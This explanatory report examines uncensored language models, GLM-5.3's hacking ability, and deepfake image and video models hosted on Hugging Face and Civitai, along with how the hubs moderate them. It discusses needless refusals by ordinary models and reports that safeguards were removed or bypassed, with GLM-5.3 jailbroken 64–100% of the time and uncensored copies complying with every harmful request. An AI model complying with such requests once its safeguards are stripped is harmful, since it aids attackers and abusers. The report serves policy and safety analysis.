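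10a Labs also reports that uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output, but this figure is doubtful. It reports 6% for RichardErkhov, another of the three accounts, but that account's 364 uncensored copies are only 1.4% of its more than 26,000 models. The percentages may cover only the repositories that the keyword search found. If so, these accounts could be general-purpose converters that process uncensored models along with everything else.

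Compressing an uncensored model doesn't restore its refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) put 55 harmful requests to a random sample of 12 compressed copies and to the uncompressed models they came from. The copies answered 68% of the time, and the uncompressed models 72%.

### Faster production

People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months to October 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The increase coincided with the release of a free tool that automates making these models, and by early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. The number of accounts that had published at least one original rose from about 640 to 1,055.

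The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it produced 54% of the 338, or about 183 a month, the other 155 still exceed the earlier rate by about three quarters. Some of those may also come from the tool, since more than a third of all originals have no record of which tool the maker used. But producers also had better material to work with.

In early 2024, 1% of new uncensored repositories were built on Chinese base models. By the second quarter of 2025, the share was 55%. Most of these derive from Alibaba's Qwen, whose downloads were rising across the whole site in the same period. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, because several of the most prolific producers still work mainly with Western models. People seem to uncensor whichever base models are popular at the time.

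### Why other counts differ

Other researchers found quite different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories, while Lin and colleagues found 11,598 two months earlier. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported just over 6,500 for July 2026.

| Source | Period | How the count was made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Search terms and names of mainstream models, then a classifier that also used each model's ancestry and training data | 11,598 |
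| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Search terms, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Search terms and known accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Tags for models without safeguards | Over 6,500 |

Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, even if its maker never trained it to refuse anything. Their list includes several ordinary models from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. Seven of these together have about 73 million downloads, roughly 40% of the total for all 11,598 models. None of the seven would count under the narrower definition, which requires someone to have altered the model.

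Sokhansanj's search terms probably bring in some ordinary role-playing models whose makers never altered the model's refusals. The July 2026 figure is the most recent, and it is the lowest because it counts only models that uploaders labeled with one of a few tags. It also misses models that were no longer on the site by then.

The totals are closer when copies are excluded. Lin and colleagues classify 8,647 of their models as compressed, which leaves 2,951. 10a Labs counts 4,018 originals and merges, over a period that includes the surge after October 2025. A few thousand distinct models, most with small audiences, is probably a better estimate of the supply than any of the headline totals.

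None of these counts is very exact. Lin and colleagues tried two simpler methods on 2,436 models they had already classified from the descriptions. Keyword matching classified 74% correctly, and a language model that read the records classified 85% correctly. 10a Labs combined keywords with GPT-5 and did not check the results by hand. GPT-5 is stronger than the language model Lin and colleagues tested, so it may well have done better. But if only 88% of its positive results were right, as in that test, about 1,400 of the 12,360 repositories would not belong in the count.

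The label is a reasonable guide to how a model behaves. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 harmful requests. The modified models complied 80% of the time and the unmodified ones 19%, with no consistent difference between large and small models. Sokhansanj deliberately chose the 20 from across model families, so the average may not hold for the whole site. Lin and colleagues found a smaller gap, 69% compared with 23%. Many models advertised as never refusing evidently still refuse quite often.

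### How many people download them

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for all the uncensored models in his data, though he had no figures for about a tenth of the models. One ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, had 38.4 million at the time. Uncensored models therefore make up a small part of Hugging Face downloads, even allowing for the download counter's many faults.

Five accounts had 61% of these downloads and 20 had 86%. (The abstract gives the first figure as the share of the top 5% of accounts. That would be about 65 accounts, which can't have fewer downloads than the top 20.)

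It is harder to tell whether people mostly download the original models or compressed copies. Sokhansanj attributes only 10% of downloads to compressed models, but 21.5% to mradermacher, who specializes in making them. Both figures can't be right unless most of mradermacher's downloads were for something else. The 10% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and tags and treated models without such labels as uncompressed.

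Hugging Face's counter also misses people who get a copy from another hub. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hubs, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Some of these hubs mirror Hugging Face to fill their own catalogues, so a model's presence there doesn't mean anyone asked for it.

### What people build with them

Lin and colleagues sorted the models by purpose, using their makers' tags and descriptions. The largest group, 44%, were described only as uncensored. About 30% were for sexual role-play, 3.6% for attacking computer systems and 2% for hateful or insulting text. The paper lists all of these as "malicious functionalities", along with medical advice and anatomy. That label is far too broad, since studying medicine and writing erotic fiction as an adult are legal in most countries.

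10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model and identified 1,643. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and programs for processing documents another 16%. In 110 cases, the application connected a model to the messaging app Telegram so that other people could use it without installing anything.

The study classifies 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category includes tools for hacking and fraud, but also any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could cover a good deal of legal pornography. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. The other 75% of projects are classified as "ambiguous". The study has no category for harmless projects, so a program that uses an uncensored model to summarise letters would be classified as ambiguous at best.

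Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent a week checking GitHub projects by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (about 6%) malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. Most of the rest were ordinary programs for private use. Part of the gap may be real, because the 10a Labs data run eight months later, but differences in definitions seem to explain more of it.

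GitHub is also a poor place to look for criminals, because they have no reason to publish their work. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models, most of which advertised finished services. They also found 52 commercial websites running on such models, 37 of which offered sexual role-play. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid the creator of the Dolphin family of uncensored models to make a new one, and community accounts then made 73 copies of it.

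### Whether easy access drives use

10a Labs argues that applications depend more on how easily a programmer can get a model than on how many models there are. Of the 1,643 projects, 499 (30%) use Dolphin models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the models' availability in Ollama's library. Ollama is mentioned in 43% of the projects' introductory files, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%.

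Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A project that mentions Ollama may still get its model from Hugging Face, because Ollama can fetch models from there too. The figures also count mentions, not installations. Without the same count for projects that use ordinary models, it is impossible to tell whether 43% is unusual, since most hobbyists may use Ollama whatever model they run.

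The timing fits the argument. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool set off the surge in new models, so the surge can't have caused the rise. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Ollama maturing, but doesn't say when that happened or measure it.

An earlier increase in the supply of uncensored models also fits the timing. By Lin and colleagues' broader count, the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, and Sokhansanj found the fastest growth in late 2024. If supply mattered, one would expect a jump in projects a few months later, because programmers need time to build them.

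The study also has no control group. As an invented example, suppose that in mid-2024 people put 1,000 new projects using local language models on GitHub every month, and 30 of them used an uncensored model. By late 2025 the total is 5,000 a month, and 160 use an uncensored one. The number using uncensored models has grown more than fivefold, but their share has risen only from 3.0% to 3.2%. Ease of access to uncensored models would then explain almost none of the growth. Some general growth is very likely, because coding agents made small projects much quicker to write in 2025.

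Lin and colleagues' data on commercial websites gives some independent support to the claim that Dolphin owed its lead on GitHub to Ollama. The websites run on servers, where Ollama's convenience matters less, and only six of the 52 used the most common Dolphin version, while 18 used the leading model. However, the websites were mostly for sexual role-play and the leading model was made for that purpose, which might be enough to explain its wider use.

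The 109 projects built on huihui-ai's models, however, were the most popular with users. They had 4,264 stars in total (about 39 each), compared with 499 for projects built on Dolphin. Someone quickly trying out an idea may use the first model Ollama offers, while developers of better-known projects seem to choose more carefully.

The evidence makes it fairly likely that Ollama's library affects which uncensored model a programmer uses. There is much less evidence on whether the library makes more people use uncensored models. A better test would follow a model as it entered the library under a short name, and compare new projects using it with those using a similar model that never got a short name.

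### What GLM-5.3 changes

For most of this period, uncensored models were fairly weak. Those in the 10a Labs data are concentrated between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop but far less capable than the best systems. The risks grew in August 2026, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find security flaws and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

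*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its skill at hacking. In one test, the models had to build a complete attack on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. In a harder test on open-source software, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero.

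One researcher also left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledge that defenders can use it too. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with open ones, but a US government centre had also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable in a published test.

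These results matter more to the question of whether to release GLM-5.3 than to whether to host uncensored versions of it. Stokel-Walker reports that, with its restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. But if an attacker can already get past the original's safeguards most of the time, an uncensored copy mainly saves effort. Uncensored copies would make a bigger difference for a model with good safeguards. They may also matter more for attacks that run unattended, where a single refusal can stop the attack.

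It is not clear how much harm has followed. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. By the end of that month, many critical security flaws had been disclosed, and Lambert (2026) was reconsidering his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. However, disclosed flaws aren't attacks, and it is seldom possible to tell from a flaw which model helped someone find it. Attackers who run a model on their own machines also leave no record with its maker, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the model has done little harm.

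### Whether hubs should host them

People who defend uncensored models usually cite security work first. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a broadcast of an NPR report, the head of an AI security company says such models help catch criminals and study attacks. A terrorism researcher adds that police may use them to simulate an attack. Someone testing a hospital's defences has to write the same code as someone breaking into it, and an ordinary model may refuse to help either of them.

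Needless refusals affect other people too. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models made for programming, medical or security tasks, where an ordinary question can sound dangerous. If Heron declined to discuss fatal doses, the nurse would have a good reason to want a version that would discuss them. Researchers who study refusals also need models that don't refuse, for comparison.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, objects to refusals on principle. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models from the public while the powerful have them would entrench their power. This worry is reasonable in a world with a few closed models, but it has less force on a site with so many models, many of which never had strong refusals.

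The case against hosting uncensored models depends on how much easier it makes them to get. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. NPR reported that a user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. That anecdote can't show how common misuse is or whether the model gave useful answers. The terrorism researcher worries less about the information than about a chatbot that cheerfully encourages an isolated person to go through with a plan.

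A column in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends securing computer systems instead. That seems right about capable states and criminal groups, but hosting may still make a difference to people who would give up if a model took an afternoon to find.

The same reasoning weakens the best-known defence of hosting uncensored models. Professional security researchers can easily make their own, so they need a hub less than almost anyone. The people who depend on hubs are less skilled, and include both the nurse with a sensible question and the person in the chat room. Restricting these models would inconvenience both groups, and nobody seems to have measured how large each one is.

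According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself show that it was designed for either purpose. In October 2026, the company took down one model advertised for cyberattacks, while others with similar descriptions stayed up. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make modern uncensoring possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the resulting models.

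A hub can also host a model without promoting it. Ollama's staff could leave uncensored models out of the library and still let users install them by typing a full address. This would delay people who specifically want an uncensored model by only a few seconds. If 10a Labs is right that some programmers take the first model that works, those programmers would more often end up with one that refuses some requests.

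## How image models for sexual deepfakes spread

Uncensored language models have enough legitimate uses that reasonable people disagree about hosting them. Few people would defend making sexual images of real people without their consent. Researchers call such images non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and both Hugging Face and Civitai prohibit them. But hubs mostly host models, not the images made with them, and people may use the same model to make birthday cards or fake nudes.

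A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image or video of a real person, whether sexual or not. The best evidence from 2024 is about adapters that each generate images of one person. By 2026, researchers were also studying image editors, which can alter a photograph of anyone.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Uploaders on Civitai could tag a model "Celebrity", and visitors could search by that tag. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt used it to count models of real people up to the end of 2024 in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. These figures date from before Civitai banned such models in May 2025 and before many of them were copied to Hugging Face.

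About 80% of the tagged models were adapters. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator that improved on earlier ones and took little computing power to adapt. By December, users were adding almost 2,400 tagged models a month.

Downloads of these models were spread unusually evenly. The 100 most popular models, 0.3% of the total, received 1.43 million downloads, just under 10% of the downloads. On Hugging Face, an even smaller fraction of models received about half of all downloads. Downloads were probably more even here because each adapter depicts one person, so a model of one singer can't replace a model of another. If so, ranking probably mattered less than it does for most models, since visitors with someone in mind could search for the name. The tag would have helped people who were only browsing. Hawkins and colleagues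 didn't measure how visitors found the models.

Many of the people depicted weren't celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one model each, while one account shared 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active accounts could slow production. Tips can't have been much of a motive, because visitors gave the makers about $1,500 in total, roughly four cents per model.

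Nearly all the models depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. In a separate sample checked by hand, the researchers found about 2,080 models of real people, 96% of them women. Ordinary interest in famous people can't easily explain this, since many famous actors and musicians are men.

It is unknown how often people used these models to make sexual images, and some users surely wanted only fan art. Only 0.1% of the models had the tag "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid the tag. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5%, and 8.6% had a tag that identified the person as a pornographic performer. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images because they didn't want to add to the problem. Their total is best read as a count of models made to depict real people, apparently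 without consent.

### Civitai and Hugging Face compared

For the hand-checked sample, the researchers searched both hubs for models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in their names. They removed the original models, quantised copies and models with few downloads, which left 15,349.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion models in the sample | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Models of real people | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
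| Models with openly sexual names or subjects | 178 (4.6%) | 233 (3.3%) |
| Flux models in the sample | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Models of real people | 186 (14.5%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Models with openly sexual names or subjects | 44 (3.4%) | 164 (5.3%) |

Hugging Face had a lower share of deepfake models than Civitai and a stricter policy, but the policy may not explain the difference. At the time, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its site, but it didn't clearly prohibit models of real people if the sample images weren't sexual.

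However, the two samples differ too much for a reliable comparison. On Civitai the researchers counted only adapters, the usual format for models of one person, while on Hugging Face they counted other derivatives too. Suppose a hub has 1,000 Flux derivatives, of which 600 are adapters. If 210 of the adapters depict real people and none of the other derivatives do, the share depicting real people is 35% of adapters but 21% of all derivatives, for the same hub with the same policy. The researchers also used different popularity cut-offs, requiring at least 10 downloads in the past month on Hugging Face but at least 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai.

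The hubs also have different users. Civitai specialises in images and had a tag for these models, whereas many people visit Hugging Face for language models or speech recognition. Greater general demand for sexual content on Civitai doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the two hubs had similar shares of openly sexual models.

A comparison within Hugging Face is more informative because the written policy and sampling rules were the same for both groups of models. Deepfake models were about fifty times as common among its Flux models as among its Stable Diffusion models. The base model, or something else that changed around the time of its release, evidently mattered a great deal. Part of the difference may come from the download cut-off, which would have excluded older adapters that people had stopped using.

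The gap between the hubs also looks smaller in downloads. Civitai's 1,085 Flux deepfake models had 721,705 downloads in the roughly five months after Flux came out, or about 144,000 a month. Hugging Face's 186 models had 75,632 in a single month, about half Civitai's monthly average. Hugging Face's counter includes repeat requests, so this comparison is rough too.

The scope of Hugging Face's policy was also unclear. Hawkins and colleagues thought that all the models of real people they found there probably broke it, while 404 Media found no explicit ban on such models. They may disagree about whether a model "represents" a person as a photograph does. Enforcement seems to have depended largely on complaints. In July 2025, Hugging Face removed only some of the models that journalists had reported, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

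Civitai's record on protecting children suggests that active enforcement can work. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. But people usually share such material in more private places, so moderation may not be the only reason the researchers found none.

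### Video models

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in video. It used adult content in general as a stand-in for NCII, because searching for NCII would have been unethical and legally risky.

The researchers chose ten families of open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month on Hugging Face. They searched for each family's name in six Reddit forums, three of them for adult content, and recorded the number of results. They searched for the same names on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models, with the adult filter on and then off, and took the difference as the number of adult models. They also counted videos on Civitai. They then divided each family's share of the adult results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the family was more prominent in adult content than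 elsewhere.

| Search results | Family | Share of non-adult results | Share of adult results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Wan 2.x | 16% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Reddit | Stable Video Diffusion | 24% | 46% | 1.9 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | Wan 2.x | 41% | 62% | 1.5 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | Stable Video Diffusion | 9% | 8% | 0.9 |
| Videos on Civitai | Wan 2.x | 91% | 94% | 1.04 |

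Alibaba's Wan 2.x model family led both counts of adult content on Civitai by a wide margin. On Reddit, the older Stable Video Diffusion was slightly ahead.

Wan's 94% share of adult videos is weak evidence that it appealed especially to people making adult content, because its share of non-adult videos was almost as large. The researchers also had video counts for only four of the ten families. People who made adult videos seem to have picked the same model as other Civitai users, much as people uncensor whichever language models are popular. The Reddit ratio is better evidence of a special appeal, but search results are a crude measure. People can mention a model without having used it, and short names such as "Wan" can match unrelated posts.

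Adult video is also an imperfect stand-in for NCII because many adult videos show invented people or cartoon characters. However, Kamachee and colleagues saw no sign that people used any of the ten families mainly for cartoons. A family that dominates adult video is probably also among the main ones for NCII, but its share of NCII could be quite different from its share of adult video.

A developer's choice of training data can also affect what people do with a model. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 186 adult models based on that version and 37,075 based on Stable Diffusion 1, a 199-fold difference. Most of this reflects overall popularity. There were 0.20 adult models for every non-adult one in version 2 and 0.49 in version 1, so the numbers of non-adult models were about

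$$\frac{186}{0.20} = 930 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{37{,}075}{0.49} \approx 75{,}700.$$

Version 1 therefore also had around 80 times as many non-adult models, and the mix of models differed only about 2.5-fold. The filtering may still have had a larger effect than that, because some Reddit users complained that version 2 was bad at nudity and celebrities, and one wrote that people had abandoned it because it was bad at nudity. Civitai hosted models based on both versions, so the difference is hard to attribute to the hub.

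Most developers of the ten video model families published little or nothing about preventing NCII. None reported testing whether someone could restore unwanted abilities by fine-tuning, which is how people make many of the adult models on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply.

### Whether hubs are a bottleneck

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain that starts with a few developers and passes through a few hubs to a much larger number of people who modify models, build apps or make images. They argue that the choices of developers and hubs have the most influence on misuse because these two groups are the bottlenecks. Besides storing files, Civitai lets people train adapters on its site, and it reported that they trained 446,000 in 2024.

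Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles reduce harm, so careful behaviour by one hub can help even though capable models are already public. They cite research on online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, although determined people could still find copies. They add that many people who make NCII are teenagers, who may be easier to discourage.

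The comparison with piracy fits some users better than others. A would-be pirate can buy the film instead, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legitimate alternative. That person might give up or turn to a ready-made app. The app's operator needs only one copy of a model and would hardly be affected if a hub later removed it. Obstacles on a hub probably most affect hobbyists who download models themselves and people who run them in the browser.

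In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) identify 11 kinds of technology that help people create, find, share or make money from non-consensual intimate imagery. One kind is "developer platforms" such as GitHub and Civitai, which they class as supporting infrastructure. Other kinds include search engines, app stores and payment processors. They warn that when someone takes down one model or app, another quickly replaces it.

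Companies that process payments may have more control than the hubs over which models spread. Civitai, for example, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Non-consensual intimate images can also spread without a hub. In January 2026, users of a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI generated up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, though the chatbot's weights were not on any hub.

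### Image editors in the browser

A Space fits two categories in Ding and colleagues' map because it is part of a developer platform and gives people a ready-made page for using a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin studied Spaces in three ways for an AI Forensics report in the summer of 2026, as the EU was moving to ban apps that digitally undress people.

They started by collecting up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks on 25 June. They then had GLM-5.2, a language model, read the code of the Spaces that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so the 3% with output moderation is roughly 15 Spaces. None of the Spaces screened users' written requests or uploaded pictures.

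The few Spaces that checked their output typically used the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. This suggests that owners sometimes keep a safeguard their software includes but seldom add one. Hugging Face could probably raise the 3% by building a filter into the standard code for new image Spaces.

The audit would have missed any safeguard outside a Space's code. A Space can send requests to a model on another company's servers, and that company may block some of them. Hugging Face may also monitor Spaces in ways that outsiders can't see. GLM-5.2 could have misread some of the code, and Bouchaud and Semenzin don't report its error rate.

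A Space without a filter does little harm if its model can't produce nudity, so they also ran the undressing test, in which seven of nine models complied. These models powered the image-editing Spaces that came first in Hugging Face's default order, and each received the same plain request, with no attempt to trick it. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, but Ding and colleagues cite a report that people had used both to put women in photographs into bikinis.

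Nine models are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of image editors, the true share that would comply could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. They were the ones a visitor would see first, so the result is more informative about what people find on Hugging Face than about image editors in general. The default order presumably favours popular editors, most of which can undress people, and nothing suggests that it favours models because they can do this.

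Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what visitors asked for and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The researchers used Google's Gemma 4 model to sort the requests and checked some of the results by hand.

Gemma classified 73% of the requests (about 790) as sexual. In 83% of those (about 655, or 61% of all requests), the user wanted to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of the people in these requests were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

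Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, whereas on Civitai in 2024 people trained a separate adapter for each person and mostly chose someone with a public following. An image editor needs no such adapter, so it exposes private individuals as much as film stars. It is also harder to moderate, because it has many ordinary uses and staff can't find it by searching model titles for victims' names.

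The 73% is a share of requests, which may differ from the share of visitors who wanted sexual images. The Spaces always failed, so some people probably reworded their requests and tried again. Suppose 50 visitors want sexual pictures and try four wordings each, while 50 others want to remove a background and try two each. Two-thirds of the 300 requests would be sexual, although only half of the visitors wanted sexual pictures. Bouchaud and Semenzin removed duplicates but, to protect privacy, recorded nothing that would identify repeat visitors.

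They call 73% a lower bound because their Spaces had no sexual branding. That is a reasonable guess for Spaces that advertise sexual content, but ordinary image-editing Spaces could have a lower share, because a new Space with no reputation may disproportionately attract people whom better-known services have turned away. It is also unclear how many uploaded pictures showed real people, or whether any of those people had consented. Even so, the share is so high that sexual requests are probably common on similar Spaces.

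Hugging Face also hosts posts that help people choose between undressing services. Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts that scored the services on how well they preserved a person's face and usually listed their prices. These posts rank products like a leaderboard, but users write them, so changing the hub's own search order wouldn't remove them.

### Hugging Face's response

Bouchaud and Semenzin sent Hugging Face their findings before publication and took account of some of its comments. The company then replied through the press. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, it reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des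 modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities.

Hugging Face's point about filtering is plausible, because a Space can run almost any program and there may be no single place where the company could reliably recognise a prompt or a finished picture. But the company could reduce the problem without inspecting every request. AI Forensics' prototype shows that automatic tests can find Spaces that produce NCII. If visitors are as concentrated on a few Spaces as downloads are on a few models, regularly testing the 100 most popular image editors would cover much of the use.

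Hugging Face would then have to deal with the Spaces that failed, preferably without removing most of the leading image editors. It could require image editors to have a working filter before they can appear in search or use its free computing. The filter would block some legitimate pictures, and people could still download the models and run them without it. But the filter would affect anyone who uses a Space because it is free and needs no installation. Hugging Face also has more control over Spaces than over downloads, because Spaces run on its own machines.

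## What happens when a hub removes a model

If Hugging Face shuts down a Space, nobody can use that page again. If it removes a model, people can no longer download the files from the model's page, but everyone who already has them can keep running them and post them elsewhere. The effect of a removal therefore depends mostly on how many copies exist by then and how hard they are to find.

### From report to decision

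Hugging Face's current content policy dates from April 2025. Its list of restricted content includes sexual content made without explicit consent, any sexual content involving minors, hate speech, terrorist content, other people's private information and material that infringes copyright (ConductAtlas, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*). The policy also covers content designed to damage or break into computer systems, content that generates malicious code, and abuse of the site itself, such as rewarding people for likes (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*).

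Most of these rules concern what a model contains or what somebody made it for. One clause also requires people to take "appropriate steps" before uploading anything to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas seems to list this clause under rules for Australian users. Read literally, the clause would apply to almost every capable image generator, because it covers what a model could be used to do.

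Any logged-in user can report a Hugging Face repository from a menu on its page. According to the site's *Moderation*, the user picks a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or other) and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

A public discussion suits a complaint that Heron outputs private letters, because the laboratory can reply and other users can add evidence. It works poorly for a woman who finds an adapter that someone made to produce nude pictures of her, because her report would reveal to every visitor what a page named "Test model" really contains. She could write to the safety address that a Hugging Face spokesperson gave the news site Transformer in 2025, but that address isn't in the reporting guide.

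The owner usually gets the first chance to fix the problem. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face wrote that it prefers owners and users to settle conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". This should work well when the owner has been careless, but an owner who deliberately hid a model's purpose has no reason to cooperate. For clear violations, the policy allows immediate action.

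Hugging Face has many options besides deleting the files. The table lists the measures in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, which quotes the current policy, and in Hugging Face's 2023 newsletter.

| Measure | What changes on the site | What someone who wants the model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the owner for changes | Whatever the owner agrees to change | Use an earlier copy |
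| Unranking | The model is less visible in the trending list and feeds | Search for it by name |
| "Not-for-all-audiences" tag | A notice covers the model card | Click through the notice |
| Gate | Visitors must log in and accept terms or wait for approval | Accept the terms, or find an ungated copy |
| Making the model private | Only the owner's account or organisation can open it | Find another copy |
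| Disabling access | Nobody can download the files, though the page may stay up | Find another copy |
| Suspending the account | The owner loses access to everything on it | Find copies on other accounts |

Copyright complaints follow a more formal process. Suppose Heron's laboratory wants Hugging Face to take down the hospital's version, which has a false licence label. The laboratory sends a notice to a dedicated address, and the hospital can dispute it with a formal counter-notification. If the counter-notification meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face gives the laboratory 14 US business days, or nearly three weeks, to take legal action. If the model stays unavailable in the meantime, a mistaken notice could keep it offline for much of its active life, because discussion lasts only 43 days on average on the model pages that have any.

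Someone who disagrees with a moderation decision can email arguments and evidence to Hugging Face's legal address. Users in the EU who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, and Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith, in a passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. But the policy sets no deadline for answering complaints. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also let the company remove content whenever it has "a concern" and close accounts without notice.

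Outsiders learn little about what comes of reports to Hugging Face. Reports open public discussions, but these presumably disappear if the company deletes the whole repository. In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee asked Hugging Face how many Spaces and other tools it had removed for making sexual deepfakes, and how a person shown in such images could notify it. She asked for a reply by 20 August, but the company doesn't seem to have published one. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell how often it uses the milder measures or whether it treats similar models alike.

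### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes the training data as largely hate speech, memes and other language from the forum. Kilcher used bots to post tens of thousands of the model's messages on the same board, and he put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

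On 3 June, the AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner pointed the model out to a Hugging Face employee on Twitter, according to The Gradient. In a comment that the AI Incident Database reproduces, she wrote that there was nothing wrong with building and testing such a model, and that her main concern was that anyone could get it.

The argument continued on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*. One commenter proposed restricting access as some medical datasets do, one of which requires applicants to pass a course in research ethics. Kilcher replied that the hub was only storage space. He also asked for an example of a concrete harm that was possible with GPT-4chan but not with older language models or a simple database of swear words.

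Kilcher's question is a fair one to ask about any removal, since taking down one of many equivalent models changes little. But his experiment weakens his point. He trained a new model for his bots, presumably because the existing ones didn't imitate the board well enough.

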